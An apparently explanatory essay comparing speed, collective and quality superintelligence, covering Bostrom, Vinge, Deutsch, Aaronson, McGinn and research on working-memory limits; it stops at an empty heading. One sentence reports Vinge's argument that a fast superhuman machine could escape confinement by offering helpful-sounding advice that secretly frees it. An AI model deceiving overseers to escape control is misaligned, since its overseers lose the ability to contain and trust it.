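# Speed, collective and quality superintelligence and the limits on each

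## What are the three ways of exceeding human intelligence?

A superintelligence is a mind or system that greatly outperforms the best human minds across most kinds of intellectual work. A chess engine does not qualify, because it beats people only at chess. In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms, and later writers have mostly kept his names for them. A speed superintelligence would think much as people do, but thousands of times faster. A collective superintelligence would consist of an enormous number of ordinary minds working together. A quality superintelligence would reason better than any person could, no matter how fast that person thought.

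The distinction matters because an advantage that transforms one job can be nearly useless for another. Suppose a competent mathematician has to write a proof of 100 steps, each building on the one before, and search through 100 independent cases. If each step and each case takes her an hour, either job takes 100 hours. Computer scientists call work like the proof serial and work like the search parallel, and most real work mixes the two. A task's serial depth is the number of steps that must come one after another because each needs the result of the last. It is 100 for the proof and about one for the search, ignoring the time needed to collect the answers at the end.

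### A faster mind

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several factors of ten. His example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Running 10,000 times faster than the original brain, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Running a million times faster, it could do a thousand years of thinking, or about 8.8 million hours, in a working day of just under nine hours.

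To a mind much faster than a human's, the outside world would look nearly frozen. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reprints a passage in which Bostrom imagines someone at 10,000 times human speed watching a friend drop a teacup. The cup takes several hours to reach the carpet, and the observer has time to order a new one, do some reading and sleep. Bostrom's figure is somewhat too long, since a one-metre fall lasts about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like an hour and a quarter at that speed. He infers that a fast mind would rather deal with digital objects and other fast minds than with physical objects and humans.

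A mathematician thinking at 100 times normal speed does an hour's work in 36 seconds. If a proof has 100 steps that would each normally take an hour, she finishes it in an hour. A search through 100 such cases takes her the same time. The speedup is the same for serial and parallel work, as long as all of it is thinking. If one step required a laboratory measurement that takes a day, the measurement would still take a day. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how much such a step limits the overall speedup.

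It also matters whose mind one speeds up. Bostrom writes of what "a human intellect" can do, while Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, refers to a typical human mind. An average person and an Einstein would presumably accomplish very different things if each were given a thousand years in a day, and only the average person fits the wiki's wording neatly.

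### Many minds

A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects, and its overall performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". People have no experience of human-level minds that run at different speeds, but they are familiar with firms, academic fields and countries, which all solve problems that no member could solve alone. Bostrom sets the threshold for collective superintelligence well above any of these groups. Neither a 50% larger world population nor a better conference format would reach it.

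He illustrates this with a planet he calls MegaEarth, which has our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's rank, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, along with far more people who are slightly less gifted. He adds that such a society need not be wise, since it could invent nearly everything and still get a few of the most important questions wrong.

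One hundred mathematicians of normal speed finish the search in an hour, plus the time needed to hand out the cases and gather the results. But they finish the proof hardly any sooner than one of them would alone, because nobody can start step 2 until step 1 is done. The extra people may have useful suggestions at a difficult step, but the rest of the time 99 of them are waiting.

*Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group that went through the book week by week, comes close to treating more minds as an inferior substitute for a faster one. A group needs work it can divide, has more communication overhead, and cannot produce any single result as fast as one fast mind can. So a comparably fast individual should do at least as well as a group at anything the group can do. One objection is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches. The post answers that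 one fast mind could also try different approaches, one after another. That seems right for approaches a person can decide to adopt, but it is less clear for ones that take a different upbringing or temperament, because a single emulation would have only its own.

Bostrom thinks one form of superintelligence could turn into another. If the inhabitants of MegaEarth kept improving their communication and coordination, they might eventually merge into a single unified intellect, and the collective superintelligence would become a quality superintelligence.

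### A better mind

A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". This is the hardest of the definitions to make precise, because nobody has encountered a mind smarter than the smartest humans. *Quality superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo and Leo in the same wiki, defines it as "qualitatively much more intelligent", which does not help much. Speed or headcount can be multiplied by ten, but *Superintelligence 5* points out that it is not obvious what multiplying quality by ten would mean.

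Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, yet they have no complex language and very little capacity for long-term planning. Ants live in large, orderly societies, and humans have intensively trained some chimpanzees and dolphins, but none of these animals matches human intelligence. He concludes that human achievement owes a great deal to particular features of the brain's architecture. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

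He draws a second comparison from neurology. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune, though the rest of their mind works normally, because they lack one piece of specialised circuitry. Perhaps all humans lack other useful circuitry, and a mind that had it could do much more with no more computing power than a brain has. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) proposes keeping machines at or below human level by restricting resources such as memory, clock speed and electricity, but acknowledges that a machine limited in this way might think at human speed and still be superintelligent in quality.

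The distinction between speed and quality predates Bostrom's book. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast. He argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers has years to devise helpful-sounding advice that would also set him free. He used "strong superhumanity" for something more than a faster mind, though he admitted that it was hard to say what. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

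The example of a sped-up dog mind suggests that speed cannot make up for every deficiency in a mind. It does not establish that humans have any such deficiency, and some critics hold that better thinking is only faster thinking with more memory.

A better mathematician, working at normal speed, might find a ten-step proof of the same theorem. She might notice a symmetry that handles all 100 cases with one argument. Or she might get past a step that defeats everybody else. If step 37 needs an idea that no ordinary mathematician has had, the mathematician at 100 times normal speed gets stuck there after about 22 minutes. The team of 100 gets stuck there after 36 hours, though with 100 people trying different things. How much quality adds beyond speed and numbers depends largely on whether such steps exist, or whether enough time or enough people would always produce the idea.

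### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the three forms of superintelligence by their direct and indirect reach. A system's direct reach is the set of tasks it can do with its current abilities, and its indirect reach is the set it can do if it is allowed to build other systems first. He claims that speed, collective and quality superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach.

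The three forms arguably share the same indirect reach, because any of them could, given time, develop the technology to create the others. The fast mathematician who cannot get past step 37 could spend ten thousand subjective years designing a better mathematician, then give her the problem. Bostrom puts present-day humanity in the same class, assuming that people will eventually build some kind of superintelligence. But any of the three could build the others much sooner than we could build the first.

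Bostrom is more cautious about direct reach. He says there may be no definite ranking, since much depends on the degree of speed or quality involved. Other things being equal, he expects speed to do best on long sequences of steps, and collectives to do best on work that divides into parts or calls for many different skills. He considers quality the most capable form "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that the other forms could not solve directly. These problems have many interlocking parts that cannot be checked separately, and they may require concepts that humans cannot form or use. Marcel Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have produced its equal.

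All this is still conjecture, since nobody has built these systems. The case for shared indirect reach depends heavily on unlimited time and a builder clever enough to make a start. Vinge's dog would build nothing however fast its mind ran. If minds below some level of quality can never produce a better one through speed or numbers, Bostrom's argument requires humans to be above that level. The fact that people can design computers is some evidence that they are, but doesn't prove it.

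Direct reach can be judged by looking for a ceiling, the level at which adding more of one advantage, with the others held fixed, stops raising what a system can do. In the search, the ceiling on the number of people is 100, because a 101st would have no case to check. In the proof, it is close to one. Extra speed keeps helping in both tasks until the mathematician reaches a step she cannot see how to take, or needs something to happen outside her head.

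### A bar set against groups

In an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence because they are not intellects. He noted that they do many things worse than a single brain, and that you cannot have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he had included groups, but he measured them against present-day groups. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* found this puzzling because humanity as a whole already far outperforms any individual, so the word "superintelligence" now seems to require much more ability from a group than from a single mind.

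*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. It sets a single, very high bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which must outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every field. In the report's example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than they do, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

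The definition limits the human experts to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, which would keep raising any bar based on human performance. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer. They could not do that in ten years with 2010 technology. In Bostrom's terms, the restriction removes the human experts' indirect reach, or at least the part that would make the comparison pointless. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They thought this might set the bar quite a bit higher, and they kept the comparison with human experts.

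Under a standard of this kind, either side of the comparison may be an individual or a group. Genewein and colleagues count the best that people could achieve, whether through one outstanding individual or a group of the ideal size. They also allow a single ASI to consist of millions of running copies. They think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level copies, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would qualify as an ASI, even though no single copy would be cleverer than a person.

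That is a sensible choice if the concern is what such systems could do to the world, but it leaves open which advantage produced the result. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years put in 300,000 years of labour. An emulation running at a million times human speed does a million years of thinking in the single year the bar allows. That is more than three times as much thinking as the experts do, but we still don't know whether the emulation solves the problem.

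### Depth and breadth in language models

People now apply these ideas mostly to language models. A language model handles text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. It produces them one at a time, each depending on those before it, so writing a single answer is serial work, while running many copies side by side is parallel work. Inference compute, which Genewein and colleagues call test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer. An operator can use it for depth, with one long chain of reasoning for a proof, or for breadth, with 100 copies that each take a separate case. Genewein and colleagues list both among the advantages that grow with better hardware, and they expect machines to gain on brains this way even if each extra unit of compute brings less improvement than the last.

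The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. In the transformer, the standard design, the computation needed to relate every token to every other grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples that computation. The limit hardly affects the search, because each copy needs only its own case, but it may well affect the proof. If step 90 depends on a result from step 3 and the text in between no longer fits in the window, the model loses that result unless it can retrieve it from outside storage. Genewein and colleagues suggest that dividing the work among many AI agents could get round the limits of any one window. That is easy to picture for 100 separate cases, but harder for an argument in which an agent must consider most of the earlier steps together to find the next one.

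## Is better thinking anything more than faster thinking with more memory?

Some critics deny that quality superintelligence is a separate kind of superintelligence. They accept that a mind could think faster and remember more than a person, but argue that a person with enough time and paper could think anything it could. On this view, a mathematician who gets past a step that stops her ordinary colleagues has only found an idea sooner than they would have.

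### The argument from universality

The argument rests on a discovery from the 1930s. Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a strip of paper by following a table of simple rules. He proved that a single machine of this kind can imitate all the others if someone gives it the right instructions. Computer scientists call such a machine universal. Most of them also accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a universal machine can carry out any computation whatever, provided it has enough time and paper. A person can follow the same rules by hand, so the argument runs:

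1. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time can carry out any computation.
2. All thinking is computation, whether a brain or a machine does it.
3. So a person could carry out whatever computation a better mind carries out.
4. The better mind can therefore differ from the person only in how fast it works and how much it can store.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) uses this argument against the fear that machines might one day be to humans as humans are to insects. He concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", limited only by speed and memory, and he expects technology to remove those limits for people as well as machines.

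David Deutsch goes further in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, arguing that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. A forum discussion called *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if the problem is speed or memory, computers can help us, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If it is anything else, he says, Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch thinks amounts to believing in the supernatural.

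Bostrom's example of people who cannot recognise a tune seems to count against the idea that better thinking is only faster thinking with more memory, because these people lack circuitry rather than speed. Deutsch has an answer in *David Deutsch*, his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He considers someone born without the part of the brain responsible for love, or for mathematical insight. He argues that this part can only be a kind of computer that exchanges signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that computed the same signals would let the person feel love or have the insight.

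This may well be true, but Deutsch thereby concedes that before the operation the person could not do the thing at any speed. In Bostrom's terms, he has argued that the ability is within human indirect reach, since people could build and install the device. Bostrom already agrees with that, but his claim about quality concerns direct reach, meaning what a mind can do as it is now.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reaches a conclusion close to Deutsch's. He doubts that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs, and he draws an analogy with computers. Turing machines can do things that finite automata, which have a fixed amount of memory, cannot, such as check whether an arbitrarily long string of brackets balances. No computer goes beyond Turing machines in the same way, because above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every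 other, only faster or slower. Aaronson grants that a human at 10,000 times our speed would be impressive, but he thinks we could still understand what that person did by playing it back in extreme slow motion.

Aaronson later turned this into a conjecture that for every AI that could physically exist, there is some number k such that a reasonably intelligent person could understand the AI if it ran k times slower. He allowed that k might be around 10^20. At that rate, a thought that took the AI one second would take a person about three trillion years to follow.

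Some people suggest that the brain relies on quantum computation, or on unknown physics beyond quantum theory. Quantum computation would not refute step 2, because a universal machine can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps far more slowly. Unknown physics might refute it, if it let brains do something no universal machine can. In an article for the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch says that he and most researchers in quantum computation find neither a plausible source of the human brain's special abilities. But the argument has problems even if step 2 is true.

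### Following a procedure and finding one

Being able to carry out any procedure is different from knowing which one to carry out. In the online reading group's 2014 discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one member imagined giving a monkey an absurdly fast universal computer. The monkey might know it wanted unlimited bananas, but it would have no idea how to use the machine to get them. The member expected to do better, but would still have to come up with the algorithms.

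The mathematician stuck at step 37 has the same problem. If she had a complete description of the better mathematician's brain, she could simulate it with pencil and paper and eventually write down the missing idea. But she doesn't have one, and if she did, she would already have a slow version of the better mind.

She could instead try every possible proof in turn. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson describes a 1956 letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel considered this. If we write proofs as strings of n zeros and ones, there are 2^n strings to check. For n = 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before any computer finishes. Extra speed barely helps, since a computer a million times faster can search strings only 20 symbols longer in the same time (2^20 is about a million). A cleverer method that took n² steps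 would need only a million steps when n = 1,000.

Nobody knows for certain whether such a general method exists. This is the P versus NP problem, the question of whether every puzzle with an easily checked solution also has an easily found one. Nearly all complexity theorists assume the answer is no. If they are right, even a quality superintelligence would have no shortcut that works on every problem. It could still notice structure that people miss in a particular problem, as the better mathematician did when she used one symmetry to handle 100 cases.

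Aaronson thinks some differences in quantity are so large that we have to treat them as differences in kind. He compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. He also denies any fundamental gap between humans and superintelligent machines. The two positions are compatible because he can believe that we could follow a machine's reasoning in slow motion while accepting that we could never get to the end of it, let alone find it ourselves.

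Deutsch says that people make discoveries by guessing at explanations and then criticising their guesses, because the space of ideas is far too large to search exhaustively. So a lot depends on how good the guesses are. No theorem about universal machines shows that humans can reach every true explanation by guessing, or that one mind cannot be vastly better at guessing than another. Deutsch's own account of prehistory suggests that universality guarantees little. He thinks early humans had brains capable of creative thought but invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures suppressed new ideas.

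Patel asked Deutsch about differences between living people. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of literacy, unable to do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch attributed the difference almost entirely to software, meaning the programs a brain runs rather than the brain itself. He said some of that software may be genetic, but that doesn't make it unchangeable. He said such people could learn about quantum computing, though they might have to learn much of a new culture first. Even if he is right, a difference in software is still a difference in how well someone reasons, and Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence doesn't specify the source of the advantage.

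More time and memory may not be enough to produce understanding. One participant in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* says that, given infinite time and an infinite notebook, he could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that small inputs give enormous results. Doing so would not make him understand the result. Another says that he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic in kindergarten, but would have had no idea why he was doing it and could not have worked out a rule again if he had forgotten it.

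A defender of Deutsch replied that Deutsch never equated computing with explaining. That seems a fair reading of the book, but it weakens the argument, because the mathematics supports only the claim that people are universal computers. The claim that they are universal explainers needs separate support. It is also hard to test, because a person cannot list the ideas that no person could have.

### One token by hand

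We can put numbers on what a person can do "in principle". Suppose a language model has 100 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and uses all of them for every token. Each parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token takes about 200 billion operations. Suppose a person working by hand averages ten seconds per operation, which is fast for multiplication.

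One token would then take two trillion seconds, which is about 63,000 years without a break or 280,000 years of full-time work. Writing down the parameters, at 1,000 to a page, would fill 250,000 books of 400 pages. A computer that produces 50 tokens a second does the same work in a fiftieth of a second, so the person is a hundred trillion (10^14) times slower. Different assumptions could easily change this by a factor of ten or a hundred, but the conclusion would be the same.

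Adding people would help a great deal, because most of the arithmetic can be done in parallel. If all eight billion people on Earth took part, each would have 25 operations, and they could finish in about four minutes plus the time needed to pass results around. Passing results around would probably take much longer than four minutes, because a model calculates in successive layers and each layer needs the results of the one before.

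People also make mistakes. At one per thousand operations, they would make 200 million in computing the token. For this reason, some members of the 2014 reading group doubted that humans could imitate a universal machine at all. One had tried it in a class and thought that even a massive team would struggle. Another replied that people could organise the work to tolerate errors. If three people did each operation independently and the majority answer were used, nearly all the errors would disappear, but the work would triple. So accuracy is probably not a limit in principle, but it is another practical difficulty.

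At the end, the person would have one fragment of a word and would not need to know what language it was in. Even if the person, the pencil and the paper together had done some thinking, the person could not use that thinking for anything else.

### A dog mind at high speed

Vinge asked whether a sped-up dog would ever reach a human insight. It seems obvious that the dog would never discover calculus. If speed can't give a dog human intelligence, perhaps it can't give a person a qualitatively better intelligence either.

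Deutsch would reject the comparison. He told Patel that animals have no creativity at all. A wolf chasing a rabbit through unfamiliar trees is running an extremely sophisticated program supplied by its genes, and another wolf in its position would do the same. Humans can create explanations, an ability he thinks arrives in one jump. On this view, speeding up a dog would not give it that ability, which humans and all possible AGIs share. If he is right, the example of the fast dog shows only that speed is useless to a mind that isn't universal.

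Patel offered the counterexample of a cat that has never seen another cat open a door, but climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto the handle. The cat seems to have guessed how the door works and tested its guess, which might be a limited kind of creativity. Deutsch replied that a program sophisticated enough to let cats jump on branches could also cope with door handles. If Patel is right and creativity comes in degrees, humans may also have only a limited form of it, and the comparison with the dog becomes relevant again.

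The dog example raises another problem for the universality argument. The rules of a universal machine are so simple that a patient trainer might teach an immortal dog to follow them. The dog could then carry out any computation, including those in a calculus textbook, without understanding any calculus. So the ability to follow the rules cannot be what separates people from dogs. Deutsch needs a different threshold for explanation, and the theory of computation doesn't establish where it is or whether there is only one.

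Deutsch thinks someone could in principle install a fully human mind in an ape's brain by rewiring its neurons, even though the ape has less memory. If he is right, apes and people differ mainly in the programs their brains run, rather than in raw capacity. That fits Bostrom's view that quality depends on how a mind works as well as on how much computing power it has. Deutsch and Bostrom disagree about whether any program could be as far above the human one as the human one is above the ape's.

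### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), argues that there are things human minds cannot grasp. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if that type of mind can never form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn sees no reason to expect this series to end with a mind that can grasp everything.

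He illustrates this with a mind in which every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, though it might notice that something about matter needed explaining. More speed would only let it run through its perceptual ideas faster. But it could follow the rules of a universal machine, because it can see marks on paper, and so it could work through every equation in atomic physics without knowing that they were about atoms.

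McGinn thinks we are in this position with consciousness. Some natural property of the brain must explain it, but looking inward shows us our experiences and not how they depend on the brain, and he argues that studying the brain will not give us the missing concept. He admits that the long failure to solve the problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". Problems can also stay unsolved because they are hard or because nobody has the right data.

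Deutsch's charge of appealing to the supernatural doesn't really apply to McGinn, who insists that the explanation exists and is natural. A different kind of mind might find it easy. Deutsch's dilemma assumes that everything explicable must be explicable to us, and McGinn denies this.

Other philosophers have attacked McGinn's argument. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that he conflates being unable to produce a true theory of consciousness with being able to produce one that never makes intuitive sense to us. They hold that his evidence, which is mostly about bafflement, supports at best the second possibility. Quantum mechanics may be a partial example, since physicists make extremely accurate predictions with it while still arguing about what it means. Demircioğlu, in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, objects that McGinn's reasons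 for thinking the problem insoluble for humans conflict with his claim that it has a natural solution, although a problem could have a natural solution that humans cannot find.

*An Evaluation of McGinn's Thesis of Cognitive Closure* defends McGinn against Vlerick and Boudry by arguing that cognitive access requires a thinker to grasp a true representation from the inside, not just to have one. This is partly a dispute about what "access" means. On either definition, though, if people can write down a theory but not grasp it, a better mind is possible. A mind that grasped the theory could presumably see what followed from it, or where it was likely to fail, without working through the calculations. Vlerick and Boudry's objection may refute McGinn's conclusion about human science, but it doesn't show that all minds are equally good at science.

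### Where speed and quality overlap

A more modest objection is that the categories overlap. The reading group's discussion started from a note in Bostrom's book that humans can solve every computable problem by carrying out the steps of a Turing machine. Someone asked whether a quality superintelligence would then be just a radically faster human.

One reply was that making a system steadily faster steadily reduces the time each task takes, while improving its methods may suddenly make some tasks take far less time. The commenter's example was dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is very hard, so programmers settle for one that is close to the best. A program that runs 10% faster solves every version of the problem 10% faster, but one that guarantees a closer approximation may suddenly make a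 particular version practical, such as getting within 15% of the best.

Another commenter thought the line between faster and better thinking was less clear. Suppose a programmer replaces a search that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n. This looks like a gain in speed, but if the program is searching through possible designs or theorems, it may find things it never found before, and the user would call it smarter. Conversely, a medical trial that adjusts as results come in is a better design than a fixed trial, but a fixed trial may reach an equally reliable answer with enough extra runs.

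The search example suggests a way to tell speed from quality. With n = 10, the new method is three times faster, taking about 33 steps instead of 100. With n = 1,000,000, it is 50,000 times faster, taking about 20 million steps instead of a trillion. A faster processor would speed up both searches by the same factor. So an advantage looks like speed if it stays the same across thinking tasks, and like quality if it grows with the difficulty of the task. The test is imperfect, because extra memory can also help much more on some tasks than on others. Giving people paper to write on doesn't rule out memory as the explanation, because they must still take in what is written a few items at a time.

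An observer who sees only one result often cannot tell which advantage produced it. The Putnam competition, a mathematics exam for American and Canadian undergraduates, lasts six hours. A student thinking at 100 times normal speed would have the equivalent of 25 days, and the examiners might well take her for a genius. They could better test whether she is one by giving her problems that competent students fail to solve in 25 days.

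### What a weaker mind would have to pay

Even if the universality argument is correct, speed and quality still differ in practice. We can define the difference by asking, for each task, how much faster the weaker mind would have to run to match the better one. If the better mind is merely 100 times faster, the answer is 100 for every task that consists entirely of thinking. If it is better in quality, the answer might be close to one for adding up a bill, several thousand for a difficult proof, and larger than any available speedup for some other task.

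Suppose an ordinary mathematician would need a century of work to find the idea at step 37. At 100 times normal speed, she would find it in a year, so speed could replace quality with a wait that someone might accept. If she would need a hundred trillion hours, an emulation of her running at a million times normal speed would take more than 11,000 years, though Deutsch could still say that the idea was within her reach.

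If the same emulation worked out the language model's arithmetic with a simulated pencil, it would need about 23 days for one token and 63 years for a thousand-token answer. It would do much better to build a computer, or to find a way to turn the results of slow searches into quick judgment.

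## Which human mental limits could a better mind exceed?

Working memory, the small store that holds information while a person uses it, limits how many things she can consider together. Writing things down helps her remember more, but it doesn't raise that limit. A mind with a much larger working memory might notice relations that people miss no matter how long they think.

### Seven items or four

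The best-known estimate of the limit is seven. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed two kinds of experiment. In one, listeners heard a tone and had to say which of a set it was. They rarely erred with two or three tones, but however large the set, their answers never conveyed more than about 2.5 bits per judgment, equivalent to telling about six tones apart without mistakes (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7). In the other, people repeated lists, and most managed around seven items.

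The limit on lists is on the number of items, however much information each one carries. People can repeat nearly as many decimal digits as binary ones, though a decimal digit carries more than three times as much information. Miller therefore counted in chunks, where a chunk is anything a person holds in mind as one item, whatever it contains.

The psychologist Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that seven was too high an estimate of working memory capacity, because people can remember more by grouping items and silently rehearsing them. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, he puts the limit of the central store at three to five meaningful items in young adults. In an experiment with Zhijian Chen, participants first learned some words as pairs, then tried to remember lists while repeating the word "the" to prevent rehearsal. They remembered about three units, whether single words or learned pairs, so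 they recalled twice as many words with pairs.

How many items people can hold in memory at once also depends on what the items are. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of about eight digits, six concrete words, four or five colours, and one or two shaded cubes. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) were still comparing Cowan's four-unit model with a rival seven-unit model, and no serious estimate is near a hundred.

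### Relating several variables

People find it easier to remember four things than to work out how those things affect one another. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed measuring a task's complexity by how many independently varying things a person must consider in a single step. "Larger than" relates two things, an addition such as a + b = c relates three, and a proportion such as a/b = c/d relates four. They thought adults could manage at most four.

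Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), using statistical interactions. If a drug works better in young people than in old people, there is a two-way interaction between the drug and age. If the gap between young and old is wider for women than for men, the interaction is three-way, and if that difference between women and men depends on diet, it is four-way. Nobody can see the whole pattern by looking at the variables one or two at a time. With two values for each variable, a two-way interaction involves four averages, and a five-way interaction involves 32.

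*How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news article about the experiment, reports that thirty academics looked at graphs of made-up interactions and completed sentences describing them. The researchers timed them and asked how confident they were. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. Some said they "kept losing information".

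The experiment was small, and some of the difficulty may have come from cluttered graphs, since the number of averages doubles with each new variable. But the participants had experience with this kind of data. With a calculator, they could presumably have worked out the size of a five-way interaction by adding and subtracting 32 numbers, even though they couldn't see the pattern.

Halford warned in a University of Queensland press release (2005) that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simpler version of a task that ignores some factors. That seems worse than getting stuck, because the worker still gets an answer and may not realise that it answers a different question.

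### Ways round the limit

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a good club player and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. For positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did about as badly as the others, though later studies found that masters keep a small advantage. Years of play had taught the master to see familiar groups of pieces as single chunks, but had not greatly increased the number of chunks he could hold in short-term memory.

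In 1980, Anders Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon reported the same thing in a student known as SF. He began with an ordinary span of seven digits. After about 230 hours of practice over 20 months, he could repeat 79. SF was a keen runner, and he remembered 3492 as a mile run in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. But when the researchers switched from digits to consonants, his span fell to about six.

Notation works in a similar way. Miller called it recoding. Someone who knows that 6, 2, 7 and 1 are 110, 010, 111 and 001 in binary can remember the twelve digits 110010111001 as 6271. Miller reported that one psychologist who practised such codes could repeat about 40 binary digits.

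All these techniques need the right chunks in advance, and people may not have them for a new problem. Chunking also hides the relations inside a chunk. Halford and colleagues give the example of speed, which combines distance and time. Treating speed as one item leaves room in working memory to relate it to other things, but then a person can't see how it changes when the distance doubles and the time halves. To see that, she has to unpack the chunk, which fills up her working memory again.

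Notes have a different weakness in that they store items without relating them. Suppose an idea depends on six facts scattered among 1,000 notes. There are about 1.4 quadrillion ways to choose six notes from 1,000, and checking one combination a second would take 43 million years. A person can sometimes shorten the search when two of the facts suggest a connection that makes a third seem relevant, but not if the pattern appears only when all six are considered together.

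With the right notation, people can sometimes avoid having to relate many items in their heads at once. Long multiplication lets a child multiply two twelve-digit numbers while handling only a few digits at a time. But somebody had to discover the method first, and a larger working memory might matter most for making such discoveries.

### Concepts built on concepts

Chunks can contain other chunks. Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011), in *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory*, give the example of paragraphs made of phrases, phrases of words, words of letters, and letters of strokes. Scientific concepts are layered in the same way. Speed is built from distance and time, acceleration from speed and time, and force from acceleration and mass. A concept's abstraction depth is the number of layers it has. There is no standard way to count them, but force is clearly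 deeper than distance.

Organizing a large subject in layers lets people with small working memories understand it. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) proves something similar for an artificial language whose structure is nested in layers. To produce a text of length n exactly, a model with no separate working memory needs a context that grows in proportion to n, while a model with one needs memory that grows only with the logarithm of n, so doubling the text's length adds a fixed amount. The proof depends on the layers, so there may be no such saving for a subject whose many parts all affect one another.

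A simple puzzle shows how a new concept can turn many relations into one. A plain 8 by 8 grid has 62 squares left after two opposite corner squares are removed. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover them all? Every attempt will leave squares uncovered, but that doesn't prove it is impossible. Exactly one domino must cover each square, which gives 62 conditions. Each domino helps satisfy two of them, so a choice in one place affects the choices all over the grid.

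If we colour the squares alternately black and white, opposite corners have the same colour. Suppose the two missing squares were black, leaving 32 white squares and 30 black ones. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so covering all the white squares takes exactly 32 dominoes, while covering all the black squares takes exactly 30. The dominoes therefore cannot cover the grid. Colouring the squares reduces 62 conditions to a comparison of two numbers.

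A mind with a larger working memory might see that dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, without using the colours of the squares. On a 2-by-2 grid, anyone can see that one domino won't cover the two squares left after the cut. A mind able to relate ten things at once might come close to seeing the 4-by-4 version, with its 14 squares, in the same way, and one that could relate a hundred might see that the 8-by-8 version is impossible. But a 100-by-100 grid has 9,998 squares after the cut, and even the second mind would need the colours or something like them. It might also be slower to invent them, because it had managed without them on smaller grids.

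Greater width, the number of things a mind can relate at once, would help most where no simplifying concept exists. If an illness depended on ten factors that all interacted, people might never find a description they could grasp. Most of the laws people have discovered relate only a few quantities. That may be because nature is simple, or because those are the laws people can notice.

Speed would help with depth (learning ideas that build on earlier ones) more than with width (relating many ideas at once). Students spend years learning one layer of mathematics before they can start on the next. A mind running a thousand times faster could do that in days, but it would still relate only about four things at once.

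### What the human evidence can't show

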